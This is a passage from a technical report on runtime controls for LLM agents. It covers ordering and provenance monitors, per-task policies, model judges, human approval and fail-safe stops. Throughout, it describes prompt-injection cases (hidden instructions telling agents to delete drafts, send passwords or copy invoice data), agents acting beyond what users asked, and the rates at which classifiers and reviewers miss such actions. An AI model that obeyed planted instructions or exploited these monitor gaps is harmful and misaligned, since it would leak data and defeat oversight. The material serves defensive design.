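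In this framework, a policy is a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the step it proposes, and a record shared by all the company's agents. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the identity and the kind of step. The shared record is necessary for rules that cover several agents. For example, a bank may have to keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about a pending deal. If an advising agent reads about the deal and then delegates work to a trading agent, neither agent's path is enough to reveal the whole problem.

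The function returns a number from 0 to 1, which is meant to be the probability that the step breaks the policy. If data sensitivity runs from 0 to 4 and the agent has read a level 3 file, an outside email scores 3/4, or 0.75. The engine combines the scores of all policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

With yes-or-no rules, each score is 0 or 1, and the engine blocks any step that breaks a rule. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the engine might block a step even though every individual score is low. The formula also treats the scores as independent probabilities, but Kyvvu's engine currently uses them as severity ratings, which nobody has compared with real violation rates. The paper reports no experiments. Its authors expect most company policies to be yes-or-no rules, which don't depend on this calibration.

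The summary's main weakness is that its designer has to choose in advance which facts to include. If it contains only the highest sensitivity level, then after the agent reads one confidential file, every outside email gets the same high score, even one that only confirms a lunch booking. A yes-or-no entry can also be too crude. A coding agent that has to scan its code for security flaws before publishing could run the scan, set the entry to "yes", and then edit the code and publish the unscanned changes.

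### Ordering rules checked by a solver

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which keeps the full trace and checks it against rules about order. In one of their test cases, a customer asks to return a digital camera. A language model was supervising the agent, but the agent still looked up the order and disclosed its details before checking who the customer was. In simplified form, the Agent-C rule that prevents this is:

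```
before  get_order_details(order)
        the agent must have called  find_user_by_email(email)
        and  the call found a user
        and  that user owns the order
```

The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C lets tool developers write small read-only functions that look up such facts in the company's own data. AgentCore's rules can't look up this data, which is why the refund tool had to check ownership in that system. The same kind of function could look up the amount already refunded for the daily limit. However, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data. Two simultaneous refunds would break that assumption, so the payment tool would still have to reserve the money.

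Agent-C handles each call as follows:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules need and adds the call to a copy of the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula, and a solver searches for some way to continue the run that satisfies every rule.
4. If a continuation exists, the call runs. Otherwise, the model has to propose something else.

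A call that breaks a "before" rule fails at the third step, because no later call can repair the violation. The language also has "after" rules, such as one requiring the agent to close a file after opening it. A missing close never fails at the third step, because the agent could still close the file later. Agent-C can detect the omission only when the agent tries to finish, and then marks the run as ending in an error.

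The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 attacks in each domain, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Agents without Agent-C had the same policy in their prompts.

| Model and domain | Attacks that caused harm, without and with Agent-C | Ordinary tasks completed within policy, without and with Agent-C |
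|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 29.4% → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 11.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 3.9% → 0% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 2.0% → 0% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because the researchers wrote rules against the forbidden actions and the software refuses any call that breaks them. The right-hand column is more informative, because it shows that ordering rules didn't stop these 2025 models from doing their work and may have helped slightly. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

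### Checking whole traces

Agents increasingly load "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular job. The instructions often include safety requirements, but usually nothing enforces them. Li and colleagues built VIGIL to turn those requirements into rules and check the trace against them.

VIGIL first converts each call into a standard event that records the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and part of its output. Reading a file therefore looks the same whether the agent used a special tool or typed a command. A language model translates the written rules into a formal language, using only names that occur in the trace. A solver checks each rule and identifies the event that caused any violation.

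A VIGIL rule can require two events to involve the same item. In the dashcam example, a step may use an estimate only if an earlier step checked that same estimate, and checking the final output doesn't satisfy the rule. The refund agent needs the same kind of rule, because reading order 5020 shouldn't permit a refund on order 5021.

For the test, the researchers hand-labelled 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 did not. They ran the same cases through AgentSpec, Progent and a language model that read each whole trace.

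| Method | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations (95.8% recall). Of its 77 alarms, 69 were correct (89.6% precision). It raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs (a 10% false-positive rate).

Precision depends on how common violations are, and almost half of the test runs contained one. Suppose that only one run in 100 contains a violation in daily use. With the same recall and false-positive rate, VIGIL would catch about 96 of the 100 violations in 10,000 runs and raise false alarms on 990 of the 9,900 harmless runs. Its precision would fall to about 9%.

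The comparison somewhat favours VIGIL. The researchers left out runs in which they couldn't identify the violation from the trace, and they had to approximate many rules for AgentSpec and Progent, which judge one call at a time. But the result fits the explanation that those rules needed history. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the gap almost disappeared. VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and AgentSpec caught 290 with 41.

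Some of VIGIL's misses came from events that never entered the trace. In one run, the rules required the agent to verify an archive before deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that created the archive and then immediately deleted the original. VIGIL recorded only that the script had started.

The researchers also ran skills published by companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Microsoft, with harmless stand-ins for outside programs. In 216 runs, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. One Databricks skill requires the agent to stop if the skill's command-line program is missing or too old, but the agent continued after its version check failed.

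Checking a trace took 4.4 seconds on average, and the language model's translation took 4.1 of those. A company could therefore avoid most of the delay by saving the translated rules.

### Tracking where data came from

A trace lists events in order, but an earlier event doesn't necessarily influence a later one. If one agent reads a secret file and then another agent, working separately, sends an email, the order in the log suggests a leak that can't have happened.

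Palumbo and colleagues therefore record provenance, meaning what each piece of data came from. Their monitor, now called FORGE and formerly the Policy Compiler, builds a graph in which every message, tool call and result is a point. An arrow connects each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The rules then follow the arrows:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
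- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one.
- The monitor blocks any outside email that is both tainted and carries a secret.

These rules are written in Datalog, a database language whose queries can follow a chain of any length and always finish. With 32 agents running at once, a typical decision took less than a millisecond.

The graph also solves the problem of the outdated security scan. In a test with the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, FORGE let the agent publish code only if the scans had run after all recent edits and covered them.

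Provenance is less precise inside a single conversation because nobody can tell which parts of its context a language model used. FORGE therefore treats each of the model's messages as depending on everything in that context. Once an agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret file, the rule above blocks all its later emails to outside addresses, including harmless ones, because of these extra arrows. If arrows are missing, the rule can fail to block actions it should.

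CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids some of this by separating the plan from the data. It plans the steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A document can then supply a value for a step, such as a name or a date, but can't add a step. CaMeL also restricts where data may go. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a fixed plan has to carry out the task itself, which limits CaMeL to single requests and prevents the agent from finding another way to do the task.

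### A new automaton for each task

*Sapien* also starts from the user's request but allows many ways to fulfill it. Suppose a user asks a personal assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include send_money, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. A rule written before the task can't name the right person, because the agent learns the name only by reading the user's transactions.

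A language model writes a policy for the task before the agent starts. It works only from the request and the tools' documentation, so hidden instructions in emails or web pages can't influence it. In simplified form, the policy for this request is:

```
list_transactions, saving the result as history
then  send_money(recipient, amount)
      where history shows that the recipient
      sent this amount last week
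```

*Sapien* turns the policy into an automaton with three states: nothing done, transactions read, and money sent. No transition leaves the last state, so the agent can't pay twice. The policy language can also offer a choice between steps, allow repetition, and let the steps of two separate jobs interleave in any order.

When jobs overlap, it may be unclear which one a call belongs to. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob. The policy allows one email search for each job. After the first search, *Sapien* keeps two versions of the state, one in which the search was for the invoice and one in which it was for Bob's question. When the agent later tries to forward an email, *Sapien* keeps only the versions in which the invoice search found an Acme invoice.

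Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", depend on content that isn't known until later. The first policy allows the agent to fetch the list and leaves the rest unspecified. Once the list arrives, the language model writes a further policy from it. If an attacker has edited the list, the new policy will permit the attacker's tasks. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user chose to trust the list, much as if its text had been part of the request.

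Each policy covers one task, so it can't enforce a daily limit across tasks. A company would need a separate, permanent rule for that.

### How well Sapien's policies hold

Most security tests plant a malicious instruction and count how often the agent follows it, so the result depends partly on how well the model resists. To measure the policies alone, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had full control of the agent. An attack counts as successful if the policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal.

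They assumed that the model writing the first policy was honest, but that the attacker could fool any model that read untrusted data. They then examined each attack in stages:

1. If the policy forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If the policy permits the benchmark's own sequence of attack steps, the attack succeeds. Only AgentDojo provides such sequences.
3. A language model that knows the policy and the goal searches for a sequence that works.
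4. People judge the cases that remain.

The baseline was an allowlist, a list of permitted tools that a language model wrote for each task. The researchers used AgentDojo's short tasks and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. They ran both with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Because of the cost, they ran only Gemini 3.8 Flash on all of Toolathlon.

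| Test | Attacks the allowlist ruled out | Attacks Sapien ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| All of Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| 20 Toolathlon tasks, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The Toolathlon attacks are harder to rule out because they are designed to use tools that the task needs. For example, while compiling interview feedback, the agent might change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire". An allowlist can't stop this, because the agent has to write the summary file. The AgentDojo figures aren't directly comparable with Progent's 1.0% attack rate, because a real model resists many of the attacks that this method counts as successful.

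Of the attacks that *Sapien* still permitted, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of text. The policy allowed the right tool with the right recipient or file, but code couldn't check whether the content was honest. This group also includes tasks in which the user told the agent to follow instructions from a source that the attacker controlled. One AgentDojo goal accounted for 36% of the successful attacks there. It only requires the agent to include a certain sentence in its answer, so no policy on tool calls could prevent it.

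Another 16% of the successful AgentDojo attacks used tools that only read data. *Sapien* often leaves these tools unrestricted so that the agent can explore, but this also lets an attacker send the agent to a web page of the attacker's choice. The remaining attacks, 2% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, exploited policies that were looser than necessary. On Toolathlon, a policy often specified the folder the agent could write to but not the file.

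The policies rarely stopped agents from finishing their work. On the full Toolathlon set, *Sapien*'s success rate was within 4% of the rate without any policy. On the smaller set, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with *Sapien* and 45 without it. The allowlist did worse on Toolathlon because it had to permit or forbid each tool for the whole task. It often left out a sensitive tool, such as email, that the agent needed. *Sapien* could permit the same tool under narrow conditions.

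The main drawback of *Sapien* is that tasks take longer. A Toolathlon task took 548 seconds on average without a policy, 577 with an allowlist and 679 with *Sapien*. Writing the policy took 148 seconds, but agents with *Sapien* also needed fewer steps, apparently because the policy gave a sensible order of work. Short tasks benefit less. Depending on the model, an AgentDojo task took 12 to 62 seconds without a policy and 66 to 144 with *Sapien*, and about two-thirds of that time went into writing the policy. The checks took less than a millisecond unless they called another model.

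### Who writes the state model

People can write the rules by hand, as Kamath and colleagues did for most of their tests. Hand-written rules are easiest to review, but small differences in wording matter. For example, their retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The rule they show accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and doesn't, on its own, check that the card belongs to the customer.

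Kamath and colleagues warn that chaining "before" rules forbids more than the rules' author intended. Suppose a company wants the agent to read the order, then check the warehouse, then issue a refund. It might require a warehouse check before any refund, and an order to be read before any warehouse check. The second rule applies even when no refund is involved, so the agent can no longer check the warehouse to answer a question about stock without first reading an order.

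To save work, a company can have a language model translate its existing documents into rules. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy for Agent-C, and an agent did exactly as well under those rules as under the hand-written ones. But translation can introduce errors. In one case from VIGIL, a skill restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translated rule left out the word "bulk" and blocked an agent from moving a single event. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking, before such rules go into use, that every requirement in the document has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the document.

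Neither check helps if the document is wrong, because a faithful translation reproduces its gaps and contradictions. Li and colleagues found that an NVIDIA skill had no limit on resubmitting failed jobs, so an agent kept requesting expensive computing time. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. A Cloudflare skill contained an example that broke the skill's own rule about handling passwords and other secrets.

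Writing a policy for each task, as *Sapien* does, suits a general assistant whose owner may ask for almost anything. But nobody reviews these policies before they take effect, and their author hasn't seen the data. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury", so *Sapien* blocked a correct booking. Another policy misspelled the name of an argument, so the real argument was left unrestricted. Checking each policy against the tools' documentation would catch the second mistake but not the first. A vague request such as "reply to Bob" also causes trouble, because the policy permits a reply to either Bob if the inbox contains two.

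The refund agent is a poor fit for this approach. *Sapien* assumes that the agent should carry out the requester's wishes, but here the requester is a customer, who may be lying. A policy based on "refund all my orders to this new card" would permit those refunds. The company's refund limits should therefore be fixed rules that its staff have reviewed, and a policy for an individual task should only be able to tighten them.

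## Using model judges and human approval where code cannot decide

The refund limits described so far compare amounts, owners and totals, which code can read from the company's records. Other rules depend on what words mean. For example, code can check who will receive an email but not whether its text reveals unreleased financial results. Most of the attacks that *Sapien* still permitted also depended on meaning.

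Rules that code cannot decide are common. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that Claude Code reads, with the program's built-in controls. An automatic classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. The true share is lower, because human annotators agreed with only about a third of the classifier's matches. For example, "Never commit secrets" has no match because a permission pattern can block a command or a file path but can't inspect a file's contents.

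When code cannot decide whether to allow an action, a company can give the decision to a second language model, called a model judge, or to a person. Code outside the agent still holds the action until an answer arrives, so the agent can't skip the check. But the model may answer the same request differently another time, and the person may answer without reading it, so nobody can say in advance exactly which actions will get through.

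### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026, Google was offering a preview of semantic governance policies, which put a model judge between an agent and its tools. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes two checks on every tool call that the agent's model proposes. One compares the call with the user's request, and the other compares it with rules that the company's staff write in plain English. If the call fails either check, the agent receives a denial message.

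*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's only rule is that it may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor with a copy to a personal Gmail account. When the agent reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete the drafts in a forecasts folder, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

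Google warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. It recommends starting in dry-run mode, which works like AWS's log-only mode, so that staff can reword the rules before enforcing them. The judge also doesn't check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* tells developers to turn streaming off, since a streamed call produces either an error or no verdict. Without a verdict, the policy doesn't limit the agent, which is a failure of complete mediation.

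The judge also relies on what it is told in the conversation. In one example from Google Cloud's *Best practices*, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The user types that a vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign without anyone confirming this with the vice-president. A coded rule could have checked the company's records for the approval.

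The same guidance recommends exact numbers such as "$50 limit" over words such as "reasonable", because the judge handles numbers better. But code handles exact numbers better still, so a $75 cap on refunds, another of Google's examples, doesn't need a judge.

### Asking a narrower question

Most of the finance rule can be code too:

```
forbid send_email(recipient, text)
       when recipient is outside the company
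       and  the earnings release has not happened
       and  the judge's answer to "Does this text contain
            quarterly results?" is anything except "no"
```

Code now checks the date and the address, so appeals to urgency or seniority cannot affect those checks. The judge receives only the text and one question. Its answer can add a restriction but never remove one, because an email that gets a "no" must still satisfy every other rule. If the judge crashes or gives an unclear answer, the email stays blocked. Staff can measure how well a model answers this one question by testing it on a few hundred labelled emails, which is much harder to do for "Is this action acceptable?"

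Judges in current products often have more power than this. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and must ask before doing anything outside it, such as reaching a blocked website. In one mode, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's settings don't change. But a wrong approval lets through an action that the sandbox alone would have stopped.

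A judge can also loosen a limit by missing a case it covers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a system in which a model labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending or deleting, and the user's rules apply to the labels. If several rules match, the strictest applies, but a rule can't match a tool that lacks the right label. In a simulation with 120 tools, rules that should have blocked a whole category missed 14% of the tools in it. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs.

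### Keeping hostile text away from the judge

A hidden instruction that misleads the agent can also mislead the judge if both read it. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a language-model classifier replaces the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the files and web pages the agent has read. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't read the file, but it can still reject the tool call because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere.

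Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input, so the agent can't use them to justify an action as "implicitly" approved by the user. When its engineers put the explanations and tool results back, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The drawback of removing them is that the classifier can't check where the agent got a detail. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up.

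The reviewer in Codex does read tool results. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, but don't explain how.

A judge that checks the content of an email has to read text that an attacker may have influenced, and a sentence saying that the figures are already public might be enough to mislead it. If a leak would be serious, the company can add a provenance rule like FORGE's and stop any agent that has opened the results from emailing anyone outside the company, because no wording could get around that rule.

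### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second takes a more careful look at whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
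| Misses among 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

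Trębacz and colleagues found that the Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in real work at OpenAI. On artificial test cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% if deletions and tampering with data are included, although the researchers often agreed that the actions it missed weren't serious.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that none of 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. This reveals little about the classifier, because only 0.09% succeeded on average without it. A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative because it used attacks designed to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

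A miss rate of a few percent may be acceptable for honest mistakes but not against a persistent attacker. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to ever give deterministic guarantees. Claude Code therefore keeps its coded limits. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode config*, rules that deny an action or require a prompt still apply and run before the classifier.

### Which actions a person should approve

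Human approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo, that could cost a lot, or that fall outside the agent's usual pattern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how companies already sort actions this way. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, makes the user watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

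Asking for human approval selectively helps because people stop reading prompts that appear often, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests.

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers thought was an ordinary coding study. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

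The testers had nothing of their own at risk. People guarding their own work would probably do better, but it is hard to believe they would do six times better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But the decline over a session doesn't depend on the comparison with the classifier.

Some people deal with frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files, and automatic approval was part of the problem in 80 of them. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing Anthropic's data, reports that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who have completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting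 can work for file edits, but it is too late to stop a payment once the money has been sent.

Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64% of actions went to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. Unlike the simulated reviewer, the testers in Anthropic's study were far from perfect even when fresh. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit the reviewer by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones.

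Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people block more of the actions they should. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. When a model screened the actions first and sent people only the doubtful ones, they blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They got fewer prompts than the first group but blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond its task.

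Some of those people may simply have wanted the lounge pass, but the study shows that an "ask" rule only postpones a decision. A company should forbid any action it already knows it would never want.

### What the approver needs to see

An approval prompt that shows only the next command may leave out the reason to refuse it. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

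*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the danger comes from an earlier step. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into report.csv. When the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

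The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
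| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version of the prompt stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and the reviewer could open the log entries behind that statement. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain because its statistical interval includes zero. The combined statement didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two versions.

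Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One likely reason is that half the requests they saw were unsafe, so they were looking for problems. In real work, a reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

Hossain and colleagues deliberately left out any verdict on whether to approve. Human-factors research supports this choice, because it shows that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. If an approval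 prompt includes a judge's verdict that the action is safe, many reviewers will probably agree without checking.

Showing people the judge's reasons may not stop them from relying on it too much. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't reliably reduce this automation bias, and people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The approval prompt should therefore make the important facts quick to verify.

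People also fail to act when a system gives no warning, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an omission error. A company that sends human reviewers only the actions its model judge flags should also have them check a random sample of the unflagged actions.

### Deciding between code, a judge and a person

The evidence suggests the following procedure for each rule:

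1. Put every part of the rule that depends on reliably recorded facts into code.
2. For any part that remains, estimate the cost of a wrong decision, and of the same mistake repeated until a coded limit stops it.
3. If the company can afford or undo that cost, give the remaining part to a judge as a narrow question that can only tighten the coded rule.
4. If it can't, hold the action for a person.
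5. If there would be too many requests for people to read carefully, tighten the coded rule or stop the agent from taking the action.

For the refund agent, this gives:

| Action | Code checks | Judge answers | Person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $120 for a returned coat | Owner, price, totals and the warehouse's confirmation | | |
| Refund $60 for dishes that the customer says arrived broken | Owner, price and totals, with one such refund per customer a year | Does the message describe damage to this item? | |
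| Email a customer about a refund | The address is the one on the account | Does the text promise money or mention another customer? | |
| Refund $900 for a sofa to a new card | The refund is no more than the price paid, and an approval exists | | Is this the customer's card, and is the refund due? |

The customer with the broken dishes may be lying, and the judge can't verify the claim. It can only stop refunds when nobody has claimed damage. The yearly limit keeps lying from becoming profitable.

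The sofa refund goes to a person for approval because the money would be hard to recover and a thief would also ask for a refund to a new card. The approval prompt should show the order, the original card, the new card and any recent changes to the account. The approver should contact the customer using details that were on file before the request, since the person making the request may be a thief.

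If the company pays 400 refunds a day, reviewing all of them at 33 seconds each would take about 3.7 hours. If only eight are over $200 or go to a new card, reviewing just those takes less than five minutes, which leaves time to call about the doubtful ones.

The monitor should accept the approval only once, and only for that order, amount and card. If the agent changes the amount or the card after the approval, the monitor has to request a new approval. Similarly, when a user overrides Codex's reviewer, the override covers a single retry of the exact action that the reviewer denied.

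## Choosing what happens when a limit is reached

When an action would break a limit, the system has to do something else. So far, the refund agent's monitor has blocked payments or held them for a person, and the car's monitor has applied the brakes. Designers have other options too, and a response that is safe for one system can destroy another.

### Responses in order of force

| Response | When it is safe | What it costs |
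|---|---|---|
| Warn | Someone can still act on the warning | No protection if nobody does |
| Deny and give the reason | Nothing gets worse while the action waits | The task may stay unfinished |
| Alter the action | A similar action is safe, and the controller learns of the change | The change comes earlier than a last-moment switch would |
| Slow down | The system stays under control at the lower speed | Harmless work takes longer too |
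| Switch to a fallback | The fallback works from the present state | An abrupt interruption of the task |
| Hand over to a person | The system can wait while the person catches up | Staff time and delay |
| Stop | The system has a safe state to rest in | All useful work |

The US Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters have a system that warns the pilot of an approaching crash and advises how to avoid it, but this doesn't help a pilot who has passed out. Hard turns can drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause a blackout, which lasts 12 seconds on average and is followed by 15 seconds of recovery. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy therefore wants the aircraft to fly the escape maneuver itself. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin installing a system that does this.

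Altering a command works well for physical machines, where the change can be as small as braking slightly harder. In software, altering a command can leave the agent with a false record of what happened. If the monitor silently cuts a $240 refund to the $200 cap, the agent will tell the customer to expect $240. Denying the refund and explaining the cap is safer, because the agent can then ask a person to approve the full amount.

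Slowing down gives people time to catch a mistake. If the company holds every refund to a new card for an hour, staff can cancel the doubtful ones. An aeroplane can slow down only so far, because it falls if it flies too slowly.

Handing control to a person also takes time. A car moving at 15 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away will hit it in two seconds, which is too little time for a passenger to look up and take the wheel. Unless the designers know that the person is ready, the machine should reach a safe state before handing over.

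### Safe resting states

Stopping is safe for the refund agent because no money moves while it is stopped. However, customers with valid claims have to wait, and after five days the wait becomes one of the hazards the company set out to prevent. An aircraft can't pause this way because it keeps moving when its controller stops sending commands.

Designers therefore have to find a resting state, in which the system can remain without breaking a limit. For a car, this is standing still in a suitable place, such as a lay-by. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may avoid one collision but risks causing another. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low, so hovering gives it time to reach a landing site. Hobbs and colleagues point out that in many resting states, a tiny disturbance is enough to push the machine out. A gust of wind moves a hovering drone, so the controller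 that holds its position has to keep running when the AI is no longer in control.

Software can have unsafe places to stop too. Suppose a program gives Maya $120 in store credit by subtracting $120 from the company's refund budget and then adding it to her balance. If the program stops between the two steps, $120 is missing from the records. The safe resting states are before the first step and after the second.

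Databases use transactions to avoid leaving a set of changes partly finished. A transaction groups several changes, and they take effect together when the program commits them. If the program stops before committing, the database discards them all, which programmers call a rollback. A monitor that halts an agent should therefore make sure any open transaction commits or rolls back. An abandoned transaction can also lock records that other programs need.

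### Undoing an action

A database can roll back only its own changes. If the agent has also sent $120 through a bank, a rollback removes the payment from the company's records but doesn't bring the money back. The records are then wrong, and the agent might pay again.

After the money has gone, the company has to use compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as charging the customer's card $120. Compensation is less reliable than rollback because the charge may fail, the customer may dispute it, or the agent may charge the wrong person. It also needs limits, since a tool that can charge customers is at least as dangerous as one that can refund them.

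Some actions have no remedy. The agent can't unsend an email that reveals another customer's address, for instance. It helps to put such steps last. The agent could reserve the refund, mark the return as received, pay the customer and then send the email. If a limit stopped it after the second step, the company could still reverse both steps.

Robots have fewer chances to roll back, since a dropped glass stays broken. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, describe a separate layer that checks a robot's action before it starts, watches it while it runs, and can interrupt it, start a recovery or let a person take over. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Other methods that checked actions in advance did equally well on that measure but detected none of the problems that arose during execution, while the new layer detected 61.3%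 of them. When conditions drifted mid-action, robots without the layer always carried on unsafely, and robots with it did so in 22.2% of cases. About nine in ten recoveries succeeded, though a simulation can't show how well a real robot would recover after dropping something.

### Auto GCAS and the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses a fallback because none of the gentler responses would save an unconscious pilot. As the aircraft flies, the system repeats these steps:

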